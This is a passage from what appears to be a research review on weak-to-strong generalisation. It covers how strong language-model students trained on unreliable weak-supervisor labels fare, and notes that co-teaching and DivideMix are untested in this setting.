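These labellers were weak only in that their labels were unreliable. One was a model with 32 billion parameters, eight times as many as the student, and all of them had access to the correct final answer. Chan and colleagues had no true labels for the individual steps, so they could not measure how many wrong labels the selection removed.

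In *Trust Functions*, the three largest Qwen3 students were less accurate when trained only on multiple-choice answers that two weak supervisors agreed on than when trained on random weak labels. Two weak models can make the same mistakes, and they are most likely to agree on easy questions, which a strong student may learn little from.

### Untested methods

A brief search found no direct test of co-teaching, small-loss selection or DivideMix on the labels of a weaker language model. In 2018, Han and colleagues left other kinds of weak supervision to future work. The closest evidence comes from the older corrections that Lee and colleagues tried on images, the preliminary tests by Burns and colleagues, and the confidence loss.

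There are reasons to expect both better and worse results than on images. With two classes, small-loss selection keeps the labels that agree with the student's predictions. A pretrained student's predictions depend partly on its pretraining, not only on the weak labels, so this agreement could be evidence that a label is correct. But the student may also have learned the supervisor's errors, and then selection would keep them. The warm-up that Li and colleagues use in DivideMix could also reduce accuracy, because students trained on weak labels sometimes started to lose accuracy within the first epoch.

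The search also found no experiment with a two-class supervisor close to 50 percent accuracy. The lowest accuracy Burns and colleagues mention for their weak labels is about 60 percent. The AIME supervisor was right only 4.3 percent of the time, but that is far above chance because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

There are only theoretical results for supervisors near chance. In the linear model of Wu and Sahai, the student either generalises or guesses like its supervisor, and no outcome in between is stable as the problem grows. A real two-class supervisor that is right 55 percent of the time would give very little information per label, even if its errors were random. If the errors followed a pattern that the student could learn, more labels would only make the student copy the supervisor more closely.
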